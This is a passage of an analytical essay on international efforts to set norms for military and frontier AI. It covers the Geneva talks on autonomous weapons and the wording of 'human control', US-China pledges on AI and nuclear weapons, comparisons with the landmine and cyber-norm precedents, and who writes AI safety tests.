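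Autonomous weapons make these rules harder to apply. Once activated, they can select and attack a target without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. Some autonomous weapons use no AI, but AI can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict.

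Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a road for six hours and destroy any tank it finds. However well the drone recognises tanks, if a bus full of refugees stops beside one in the fifth hour, an attack that seemed lawful at launch may have become disproportionate, and nobody is watching. A target's legal status can also change. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to ordinary service. Soldiers also stop being lawful targets when they surrender or wounds put them out of action.

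States agree that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but disagree on whether it is enough. Russia told a meeting in September 2026 that it saw no convincing argument for extra restrictions, and that autonomous weapons had big advantages for complying with the law. It also said each state should choose its own methods of human control, according to the transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria replied that armed forces needed legal clarity, because many separate national interpretations could undermine the law. ThePrint reported that other supporters of new rules see a gap in accountability, since humanitarian law places duties on states and people but not on machines.

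The ICRC wants two rules that go beyond existing law. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would restrict other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. This would rule out an autonomous drone attacking a bus on the basis of who had been using it. A commander can check limits like these before launch, without relying on a machine to judge a changing scene. The rules would prohibit some attacks that are lawful today, which gives military powers a reason to resist them.

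### Three years of drafting in Geneva

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. A group of governmental experts has led the work since 2017. By 2019 it had agreed that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for their use.

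In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts could draft the contents of an agreement as long as they left open whether it would be binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text" and revised it throughout the talks.

Governments disagreed even about how to define a lethal autonomous weapon system. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) defines it as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on the word "lethal", while most states feared that it would exempt weapons that only injure people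 or destroy objects. The draft kept the word but added that a system still counts if armies can use it without killing anyone. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that perform all three tasks, partly to exclude guided missiles. Britain, Switzerland and others thought that including "identify" made the definition too narrow.

In the last week of talks, In den Bosch said on the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its makers designed it for. According to the UN transcript, he also said that soldiers have chosen the target when they pick out a particular group, such as an enemy formation, themselves. But a system falls within the definition if they give it only a category, such as tanks, and it selects which tanks to attack.

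The drafters also had trouble with verbs. According to the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), In den Bosch removed one paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which implies a treaty, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. Türkiye accepted "must" only on the understanding that it restated each country's existing obligations. Some governments resisted any increase in their obligations, even in a text that everyone knew was not binding.

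The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes late changes that some states, including Russia and the United States, had insisted on. The final version does not mention design and development, ethics, or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It refers only to the law of armed conflict, while earlier drafts had included international law more broadly. In its August working paper, the ICRC had called the passage on predictability and reliability essential.

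The report still contains a definition, a requirement of human control and restrictions on systems that can't comply with humanitarian law. Those restrictions come close to what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would call a shallow agreement, since the law already forbids armies to use such weapons.

### "Control and human judgment"

The draft had long referred to "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which most states supported. During the final week, In den Bosch proposed "control and human judgment" instead. The order mattered, for reasons recorded in the UN transcript of that debate.

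Israel objected that the old phrase suggested continuous human supervision, whereas people can also exercise judgment when they design a weapon or plan a mission. Britain said that human mechanisms were only one part of the controls an army needs. Pakistan warned that if the text described only the judgment as human, readers might conclude that a machine could control itself. Norway called the old phrase "already a major concession" but would accept the new one if the rest of the text protected the human role.

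The dispute was about human control after launch. Norway and Pakistan wanted people to be able to act on their judgment while the weapon operates, because commanders may have to reassess an attack as circumstances change. Singapore replied that an air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Norway said that a person must be able to apply a new judgment to the weapon if the law requires one, but that it was not asking for constant control.

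In the drone example, Norway's wording would require some way to call off the attack when the bus arrives. Israel's wording could allow an army to rely on the limits it programmed before launch, as long as the attack complied with the law.

The two sides were closer than their wording suggests. The ICRC, which strongly supports new rules, told the group that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over a weapon, but does require people to control its effects in a particular attack. The United States had argued that judgment and control are useful guidance but not existing legal requirements. But after the group adopted the report, the American delegation praised it for explaining why both are necessary to uphold the law.

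Countries remained further apart on practical limits, such as where a weapon may operate, for how long and against which targets. Pakistan and Bangladesh wanted to make these measures compulsory, while Israel considered them examples that an army could use where appropriate. Norway praised the chair's compromise because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. The chair's draft left out a limit on how many attacks a weapon may make on its own. Norway and Nigeria asked to restore it because it would force an army to reauthorise the weapon from time to time.

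Before the group adopted the report, Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. It added that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument. Less than three weeks later, Türkiye joined the September call for mandatory testing of frontier models.

### The review conference and the votes in New York

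By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, and 70 of them were CCW parties, according to Human Rights Watch. A year earlier, 42 parties had joined a Brazilian statement that favoured negotiating an instrument but didn't specify whether it should be binding. Support was therefore growing quickly, but the CCW works by consensus, so a majority can't overrule the rest. The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

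The CCW's review conference ended before dawn on 21 November 2026. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and Russia's procedural objections forced the organisers to cancel several meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The parties gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the outcome as a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

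The new mandate is somewhat stronger than the old one, because the experts must now produce an instrument, not just its elements. But the governments that blocked a binding mandate in November can also block a binding text in 2028.

Resolutions on autonomous weapons pass easily in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In its disarmament committee, 164 states supported the first resolution in November 2023, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). The campaign counted 161 supporters in 2024 and 156 in 2025, and the ICRC counted 163 in October 2026.

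Support for the resolutions started at about 85 per cent of UN members, far above Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third threshold, and has barely changed since, but the request has become stronger. The 2025 resolution asked the Geneva group to complete its elements "with a view to future negotiations". The ICRC describes the 2026 resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument.

Support from the most powerful states has weakened. The full Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States, which had voted for the previous year's text, joined Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi in voting against. China abstained, as did Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Bruun and colleagues attribute the American change partly to the new administration and partly to international tensions and the text itself. The United States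 also voted against a separate resolution on other military uses of AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions.

### Declarations on wider military use

Armies also use AI to analyse intelligence, plan operations and manage supplies. Governments have less developed positions on these uses. Bruun and colleagues note that 73 states sent the UN their views on autonomous weapons in 2024, but only 31 sent views on other military uses of AI a year later.

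The United States led work on the first broad text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in 2023. States that endorse it promise to keep military AI within a responsible human chain of command, to test it, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than fifty states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. An early version also included human control over nuclear weapons, but the final text of November 2023 did not.

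The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on responsible military AI. About sixty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a modest call to action in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, and neither the United States nor China did.

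Support shrank as the texts became more concrete, which also happened with the civilian declarations on testing. Governments told the UN that initiatives outside it could be useful, but some feared these initiatives would fragment the rules.

### A supplier's limits and the state

A company can try to keep people in control by refusing some military uses of its models. In early 2026 Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk.

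In June, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet*. It also directs them to adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers. In May, the Pentagon had agreed with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on classified networks.

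The rule against disabling a system applies to technology the armed forces already depend on, so it doesn't force a company to sell them a model. For a company that wants to set conditions in advance, the number of suppliers matters more than this rule. If one of eight suppliers refuses a particular use, officials can turn to the other seven, and the company loses business without necessarily preventing the use.

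The administration can argue that elected leaders and the commanders under them should decide how the country fights. According to the fact sheet, commanders remain accountable through a chain that leads to the president. That is a serious argument against letting a private firm switch off a weapon during a war, but it also means that a company's voluntary commitment can't replace a rule on governments. The government will set the limits on its own conduct, because the memorandum orders the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomy in weapons, which has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

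### From Lima to Shenzhen

The clearest understanding between Washington and Beijing concerns nuclear weapons. After Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima in November 2024, the White House announced that the two leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary included the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Both governments put the principle in writing, but they did so in separate accounts and set up no way to check compliance.

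The Lima promise is narrow. Software could still interpret radar signals and recommend a strike, as long as a person made the final choice. A leader with only a few minutes to decide might find it hard to reject such a recommendation. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint, which called for human control over the actions that inform a nuclear decision as well as those that carry it out.

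In September 2026 the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could help one government explain to the other that a malfunctioning system was not an attack, but it doesn't limit what either side may build or deploy.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him in the same interview describing an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being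 involved".

These are three different promises. Suppose a general orders an invasion and then sends thousands of drones to choose their own targets. The general has kept the last promise, because a human launched the operation, but has broken the first, which covers any military decision. Whether the drones violate the second depends on what counts as a major action.

The Chinese account also differed. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That sentence covers all AI without singling out military decisions, and it reports Xi's proposal without stating that Trump agreed. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026), found that no written statement released after the talks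 contained the agreement Bessent described.

Trump was less specific, speaking of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not of regulations that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. The White House did not answer the reporter's request for more detail about the agreement. Bessent insisted that the agreement had nothing to do with competition over AI, in which he said the United States had to stay ahead.

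The timing also makes it hard to treat the Shenzhen talks as a change in American policy. Bessent gave the interview on 20 November, and by early the next morning the CCW conference had ended without the binding mandate that American diplomats had opposed. On 30 September, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the armed forces' use of AI and drones. The promise to keep a human involved is loose enough to be compatible with both the opposition to a mandate and the planned command.

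### Wording that would settle the meaning

Human control is already a norm in a general sense. No government in the debates described here claimed a right to give it up altogether. Even Russia, which opposes new restrictions, cites human control as a way to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with the law. Such justifications are, by Finnemore and Sikkink's measure, evidence that states expect disapproval for abandoning the principle.

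Human control of weapons has hardly become a firmer commitment. The text grew more precise over three years of drafting, then less precise in the last days. States' obligations did not change, and no outside body can interpret the rule or inspect a weapon. So far, "human control" is mainly a phrase that each side interprets in its own way, although their interpretations have moved closer together. The nuclear promise is the exception, since Washington and Beijing have both stated it in similar words, but it covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

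The wording of the next texts could show whether the shared phrase is becoming a common rule. The table compares wording that states or officials have used or proposed with wording that would be less open to interpretation.

| Subject | Wording that each side can read differently | Wording that would show hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Control after launch | People exercise control "directly or indirectly" | A person must be able to stop or redirect the weapon whenever the law requires a new judgment |
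| Practical limits | Measures "can include, where appropriate" | Every mission must have set limits on area, duration and number of attacks |
| Targets | Any target that existing law allows | No autonomous attacks on people, and only on objects that are military by nature |
| Checks by others | Voluntary exchanges about national practice | Regular reports on each state's legal reviews, in a common format |
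| US-China agreement | A human is involved in "major military actions" | A joint text in both languages that lists the actions and defines involvement |
| Nuclear weapons | Human control over "the decision to use" them | Human control that also covers warning systems and advice to leaders |

The first row matters most for conventional weapons, because the Geneva delegations came close to agreement there. Norway's version allows for Singapore's air-defence problem and expressly rejects constant supervision. If the United States and Israel accepted this version, they would take on a duty that careful programming alone can't satisfy. U.S. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgment in the armed forces' use of AI, but Congress has passed neither.

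## What earlier norms show about speed and about absent great powers

The United States and Russia opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons in November 2026, as they had opposed a ban on landmines in the 1990s. Other governments signed a landmine treaty without them about five years after the campaign for one began. On cyberattacks, governments kept the main adversaries in the same talks, and after 22 years they have eleven voluntary norms and a permanent forum for discussing them. These two histories, along with the much slower spread of women's suffrage, can be used to test the claims that AI norms are forming "rapidly" and that no norm counts without the United States and China.

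### Women's suffrage

Finnemore and Sikkink begin their account of women's suffrage in 1848, when campaigners for women's rights met at Seneca Falls in New York State. Activists did not found an international suffrage association until 1904. In the 82 years to 1930, twenty countries gave women the vote, and some 48 more did so in the next twenty years. The average pace rose from one country every four years to more than two a year. Before 1930, no country had acted without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but later adopters often faced no such pressure.

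These averages exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because no country gave women the vote until the 1890s. Counted from 1890, the early pace was one state every two years. Some of the later adopters must also have been new countries, because 68 states had adopted women's suffrage by 1950 and only about sixty existed in 1930, when twenty states were about a third of the world's total. A new state may find it easier to include women in its first constitution than an old state does to change its electorate.

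New Zealand, Australia and Finland adopted women's suffrage first. Britain and the United States, both great powers, followed ten to twenty years later. Each country could also carry out the norm alone, so women in New Zealand could vote whatever the United States did.

### The landmine ban

Williams (1999) recalls in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* that most governments and armed forces called a ban utopian when campaign groups formally launched their effort in October 1992. Petrova (2019) studied how governments came to support the ban in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*. The table uses Petrova's counts, except for the May 1997 figure, which comes from Finnemore and Sikkink.

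| Date | States | What they had done |
|---|---|---|
| August 1994 | 4 | Declared support for a ban |
| October 1995 | 21 | Declared support for a ban |
| 22 April 1996 | 29 | Called for an immediate ban |
| October 1996 | 50 | Joined the first Ottawa conference as full participants |
| May 1997 | 60 | Supported the ban |
| June 1997 | 97 | Endorsed the Brussels Declaration, which backed the treaty process |
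| December 1997 | 122 | Signed the treaty |

Support grew from four states to 122 in forty months, even though governments had to do more to count as supporters by the end. Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 states ratified the treaty in December 1997, but that month's ceremony was for signing, and 122 states signed.

Supporters of the ban succeeded partly because they changed forums. Governments had been discussing mines under the CCW, the treaty under which they now discuss autonomous weapons. In April 1996, once it was clear the CCW would not produce a comprehensive ban, Canada said it would hold its own meeting. That October its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, launched separate negotiations, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*. The invitation asked governments to commit to a binding ban as early as possible. Opponents therefore could not join the talks and use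 a consensus rule to weaken the text.

The treaty also influenced at least one great power that stayed outside it. In 2014 the Obama administration announced that the United States would adopt almost all of the ban. Bower's *Entrapping Gulliver* attributes this to campaigners and American politicians who used gaps between the government's words and its actions to draw officials into a long debate about the harm mines do. But the Trump administration reversed these limits in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). A later government can reverse a policy adopted under this kind of pressure.

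Russia, another absent power, has done more damage to the ban, and has used antipersonnel mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 that they were leaving the treaty, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). All five border Russia or lie near it, and they are the first countries to leave. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start making one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Ukraine, still a member, has said it is suspending the treaty and has made and used new mines, in breach of its obligations.

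Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that the ban still has 162 members despite the withdrawals, including Lebanon, which joined recently. At least 22 members publicly expressed concern about the departures, and the departing governments cited regional security to justify leaving, as one would expect if the norm still had some force. The history shows that a large majority of states can build a norm without the great powers and keep it for decades, but that members may leave if a powerful neighbour outside the treaty threatens them.

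### Two decades of cyber norms

The UN first convened a group of governmental experts on cyber security in 2004. According to *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an Indian Express opinion article by a defence and technology adviser, the experts spent about a decade establishing that international law applies in cyberspace. In 2015 they agreed on eleven voluntary norms. For example, a state should not attack another's critical infrastructure or knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful cyber operations. The General Assembly endorsed the norms.

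The next group of experts deadlocked in 2017 over self-defence and humanitarian law. In 2018 the General Assembly created a Russian-sponsored working group open to all members and, in parallel, another expert group backed by the United States. In 2021 both groups reaffirmed the same eleven norms.

The General Assembly endorsed a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, in 2025. It held an organisational session on 30 and 31 March 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Global AI governance and emerging regulatory approaches*, and its first substantive meeting in July. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Russia argued for binding rules at the July meeting, while most Western states, led by the United States, wanted voluntary ones. Russia opposes binding rules on autonomous weapons, however, so these positions are not fixed by principle.

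Keeping adversaries in the talks also gives each of them the power to obstruct. Any state can exclude an outside organisation from the Global Mechanism without giving a reason. According to Hakmeh and Kaspar's *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (2026), states blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied in 2026, and Russia alone objected to 43. European countries turned down some Russian groups in return. At the July meeting, delegates such as Nicaragua's and Venezuela's argued that even the leaders of the body's working groups should need the consent of every member, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR.

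It is doubtful that the norms changed what states do. CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* argues that consensus documents have accumulated without any meaningful change in behaviour. Its main example is online fraud run from large compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, which has taken an estimated $75 billion from victims since 2020. The locations are known, and under a 2015 norm states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used this way, but nobody has enforced it. The Indian Express article is less harsh, crediting the norms with building habits of consultation and a common language even without enforcement.

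The article draws two lessons for AI: consensus norms are possible only when the main adversaries take part, and a decade of consensus-building is too slow for a technology that changes every few months. These lessons are hard to follow together because including the adversaries is a main reason the cyber talks took so long.

### How great-power opposition can help a norm

Scholars usually explain new norms either by the support of great powers or by the success of other actors despite great-power opposition. Petrova argues that a norm can also take off because great powers oppose it. The evidence comes from two treaties that the United States, Russia and China opposed: the landmine ban and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area.

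Petrova, in *Status-Seeking and Non-Hegemonic Normative Development*, explains the mechanism mainly through developing countries. African and Latin American governments wanted to show independence and improve their standing. Because the United States obstructed the ban, a government that backed it could present itself as more humane than a superpower. Campaigners encouraged this by publicly praising governments that took the lead, so that others competed for the same credit. Petrova argues that ambition and praise drive the early part of a cascade more than imitation and shaming do, and that the cascade starts sooner than the one-third rule suggests.

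Each ban had the support of about 30 states, or 15 per cent of the total, when a government announced separate negotiations. Support for the cluster munitions ban had grown from eight states to 30 in about ten days at a CCW conference in November 2006, just before Norway announced its initiative. In December 2008, 94 states signed the treaty. However, both bans are successes, as are the cases behind the one-third rule.

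Some conditions for a similar process exist in AI. Norway led the cluster munitions talks, and Canada led the landmine talks. In September 2026, Norway and Finland launched a call for control of frontier models, which Canada, Kenya and South Africa joined. President Trump's speech to the General Assembly gave campaigners the kind of opponent that Petrova describes.

The organisers have not competed for moral leadership, which would mean criticising the governments they hope to win over. President Stubb of Finland wanted to build momentum until the United States and China joined, so the organisers had reason to avoid provoking either. Their approach may be wise, but it gives up much of the energy that drove the two weapons bans.

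Supporting the September call is also much easier for most governments than giving up mines was. Finland, Estonia and Latvia joined the call about a year after giving notice that they would leave the landmine treaty. They left the treaty because it limited their own defences while Russia ignored it, whereas the AI call would mainly restrict companies in other countries. The two decisions are consistent, but they suggest that these governments' support for the AI call has not yet faced a comparable test.

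### Which precedent fits AI

The landmine precedent works best for rules that a state can usefully follow alone. A country that clears its minefields has safer farmland even if its neighbours leave their own mines in place. Similarly, a government could forbid its own army to use autonomous weapons against people, which would protect some people whether or not the United States and China agreed.

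A rule against releasing dangerous frontier models would be hard to enforce without the United States and China. The two countries have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the UN's scientific panel. If the other 191 UN members enforced the rule on their own territory, it would directly cover about a tenth of that computing power. Refusing to buy untested models would give them some influence over foreign developers, but it would not prevent an accident inside an American or Chinese laboratory.

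China's release of open-weight models makes the problem harder, because anyone can download and run them. According to the Indian Express article, these models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, so rules that covered only Western developers would miss them. Safeguards would have to apply before Chinese companies published a model, which requires China's consent. The United States and China are therefore critical states for testing, capability thresholds and inspection.

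Limits on frontier models count for little without the two powers, but many other AI norms can matter without them. Even for frontier models, the cyber talks are an imperfect guide. Cyber norms need broad agreement because a cyberattack can come from almost any country. Far fewer governments control the development of frontier AI, so a deal between the two powers could cover most of it without consensus at the UN. Their new channel for reporting AI incidents is a small start.

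The two precedents also differ in how strict their texts were. Canada admitted governments that had already accepted the aim of a ban, and got a strict treaty without the great powers. The UN opened the cyber talks to everyone, which led to weak norms that all could accept. AI diplomats would like a strict text that includes both the United States and China, but neither process got the great powers to accept strict terms. The Indian Express article suggests that middle powers should build a system that the two countries can join later, which is close to Stubb's plan. The organisers would then have to choose between a strict text now and one mild enough to attract both countries.

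Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons face an earlier version of this choice. In September 2026, 76 states wanted to negotiate binding rules, more than twice as many as supported a landmine ban when Canada moved outside the CCW. So far they have stayed in the CCW, where the parties have just given experts two more years. In *How not to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer compare the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against landmines and blinding lasers, and judge its strategy suboptimal. Supporters may also have stayed because armies expect more from autonomous weapons than they did from mines, which could make a treaty without the main producers seem less valuable.

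### Counting to 64

The table compares current support for AI texts with the one-third mark (about 64 of the UN's 193 members) and with the 15 per cent at which support began to rise quickly in Petrova's two cases.

| Commitment | Countries | Share of 193 | What one more supporter would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban, April 1996 | 29 | 15% | Support giving up a weapon immediately |
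| Call for control of frontier models, September 2026 | 20 | 10% | Back mandatory testing, with no duty to legislate |
| Talks on binding rules for autonomous weapons, September 2026 | 76 | 39% | Support negotiating a treaty |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 | 47% | Take note of voluntary schemes |

The September call has 20 countries, 44 short of Finnemore and Sikkink's third. Hindustan Times reported that it remains open to new signatories. Eight of the 20 are EU members, and if the other 19 EU members joined, the call would have 39 countries, or 20 per cent. That would exceed Petrova's 15 per cent but fall 25 countries short of a third, and the call would still include neither of the two states that matter most.

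The New Delhi Declaration easily passed 64 endorsements, but it requires so little that the number means almost nothing. States that adopted women's suffrage had to change who could vote, and states that adopted the mine ban had to give up a weapon. For April 1996, Petrova counted only governments that wanted an immediate mine ban and left out those that favoured an eventual one. Including every government that wanted fewer mines someday would presumably have made the total much higher, but a weaker predictor of what followed.

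A vague text also can't start a cascade in the usual way, because supporters can't criticise anyone for breaking it. A ninety-first signature on the New Delhi text would put no pressure on the countries that haven't signed, except perhaps by making it more uncomfortable to be absent from a long list.

The talks on autonomous weapons are a harder case for the one-third rule. The 76 supporters want negotiations to start, which is a definite step, and they exceed the rule's threshold of 64, but the most powerful opponents have not changed their position. A cascade may be near and need only a government willing to host separate talks. Or the 76 may not yet count as adopters, because wanting to negotiate is still much easier than accepting a ban. The second interpretation fits the theory better, because the supporters have not agreed on what they would prohibit.

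### "Rapid" compared with what?

AI diplomacy is fast by the standards of two earlier norms. The September call came 34 months after the Bletchley summit, whereas cyber diplomats took eleven years to agree on voluntary norms and suffrage campaigners took 82 years to persuade twenty states.

Compared with the landmine ban, the formation of AI norms looks ordinary or slow, depending on when the landmine effort is taken to have started. Thirty-four months after campaigners began in October 1992, between 15 and 18 states supported a ban, about as many as joined the September call. But 34 months after the first four governments declared their support, 97 had endorsed the Brussels Declaration. Bletchley falls between these two starting points, since governments there accepted that frontier AI was dangerous but did not demand any particular rule. The landmine campaigners also wanted a binding treaty,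 and they had one a few months after the Brussels Declaration. No group of governments has begun to negotiate a treaty on frontier models.

AI itself is changing much faster than any of these norms. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by the nonprofit METR, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. On mostly software tasks, that length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

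The British government announced the Manchester Compact on 30 November 2026 and wants G20 leaders to adopt it a year later. If the trend in task length held, models would by then complete tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Task length would grow a hundredfold over the two-year mandate of the experts on autonomous weapons. It would grow about fifteenfold even in the 14 months that landmine negotiators needed to get from the first Ottawa conference to the signing.

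The doubling rate is more reliable than the task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the task lengths 2.3 times too high or too low. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Data from OpenAI and Google show models handling much shorter tasks inside those companies, and OpenAI's figure at 80 per cent success rose far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Even at the slowest rate the UN panel mentioned, a doubling every seven months, task length would more than triple before the Manchester summit, and the diplomats would still be behind.

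AI norms are forming more quickly than most earlier norms did, though no faster than the landmine ban, but they are forming slowly compared with the technology they are meant to govern. The landmine negotiators didn't have to keep up with a changing technology, because a mine in 1997 was much the same weapon as in 1992.

The gap matters more for some rules than for others. The principle that a human should decide whether to use nuclear weapons doesn't need rewriting when models improve, but a list of required tests or a capability threshold might. Such details would make the September call precise enough to enforce. To keep them useful, governments would have to let an expert body revise them between summits, which means delegating more authority than any of the AI declarations has so far.

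## What states and companies lose by staying out

The United States and China would probably stay out of a strict text on frontier models, at least at first. One argument for joining anyway is that states and companies that do not join, sign or help draft a text let others decide what counts as safe, legal and acceptably risky. Different people make those three decisions, and a state or company loses something different by missing each one.

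### Who writes the tests for safety

When an official or a buyer calls a model safe, they usually mean it has passed certain tests, so the people who write the tests decide much of what "safe" means. Some of those people work for governments. Ten governments, counting the EU as one, founded an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya were among them, but China was not. The members have since dropped "safety" from the network's name, and it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

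The network can't bind anyone, and a country outside it can copy whatever methods its members publish, though it has more trouble getting its own concerns tested. If the Vietnamese government wants to know whether a model that refuses to explain in English how to make a nerve agent will also refuse in Vietnamese, it has to run the test itself or hope that a member does. But the institutes may not keep their leading role. Participants in the July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise generally wanted a wider group of independent evaluators as well.

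Technical standards are another source of definitions. Committees of experts write them to specify, for example, how to run a test or what records to keep. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, point to a collection of more than 1,400 standards on AI and related subjects. They found that companies don't know which to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. With so many standards, a state or company usually loses little by missing one committee.

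A company loses more by staying out of standards work when a law gives the standard legal effect. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a company complies if it follows a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the EU has listed in its official journal. A company may also rely on the EU's code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but it gets no formal presumption, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. A European committee has approved its first standard to support the Act, but no harmonised standard yet covers general-purpose models. Once one does, a developer that took no part in the drafting may have to redo its tests using the committee's methods or convince regulators that its own are as good.

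Chinese institutions also write tests, and some of these tests treat politics as a safety matter. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a safety benchmark from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology whose "content safety" category covers "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty, historical issues and major national policies. A model could presumably lose safety marks for what it says about Taiwan.

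The academy is also behind the July 2026 invitation to organisations worldwide to pool their tests. If a foreign regulator or a large buyer adopted the academy's benchmark in full, an American developer would have to change its model's answers or accept a poor safety score. *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2025) argues that China is already exporting its model of AI governance and that democracies which fail to act may let others define the future of speech. The benchmark is an example of what China could export, but it is not evidence that any other country has adopted it.

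### How far European law reaches

A government's refusal to endorse a declaration doesn't exempt its companies from the laws of the foreign countries where they sell. The AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. The European AI Office has been able to enforce it against them since 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that models on the market before August 2025 get a transition period.

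The Office used these powers within weeks. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Office had sent questions to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

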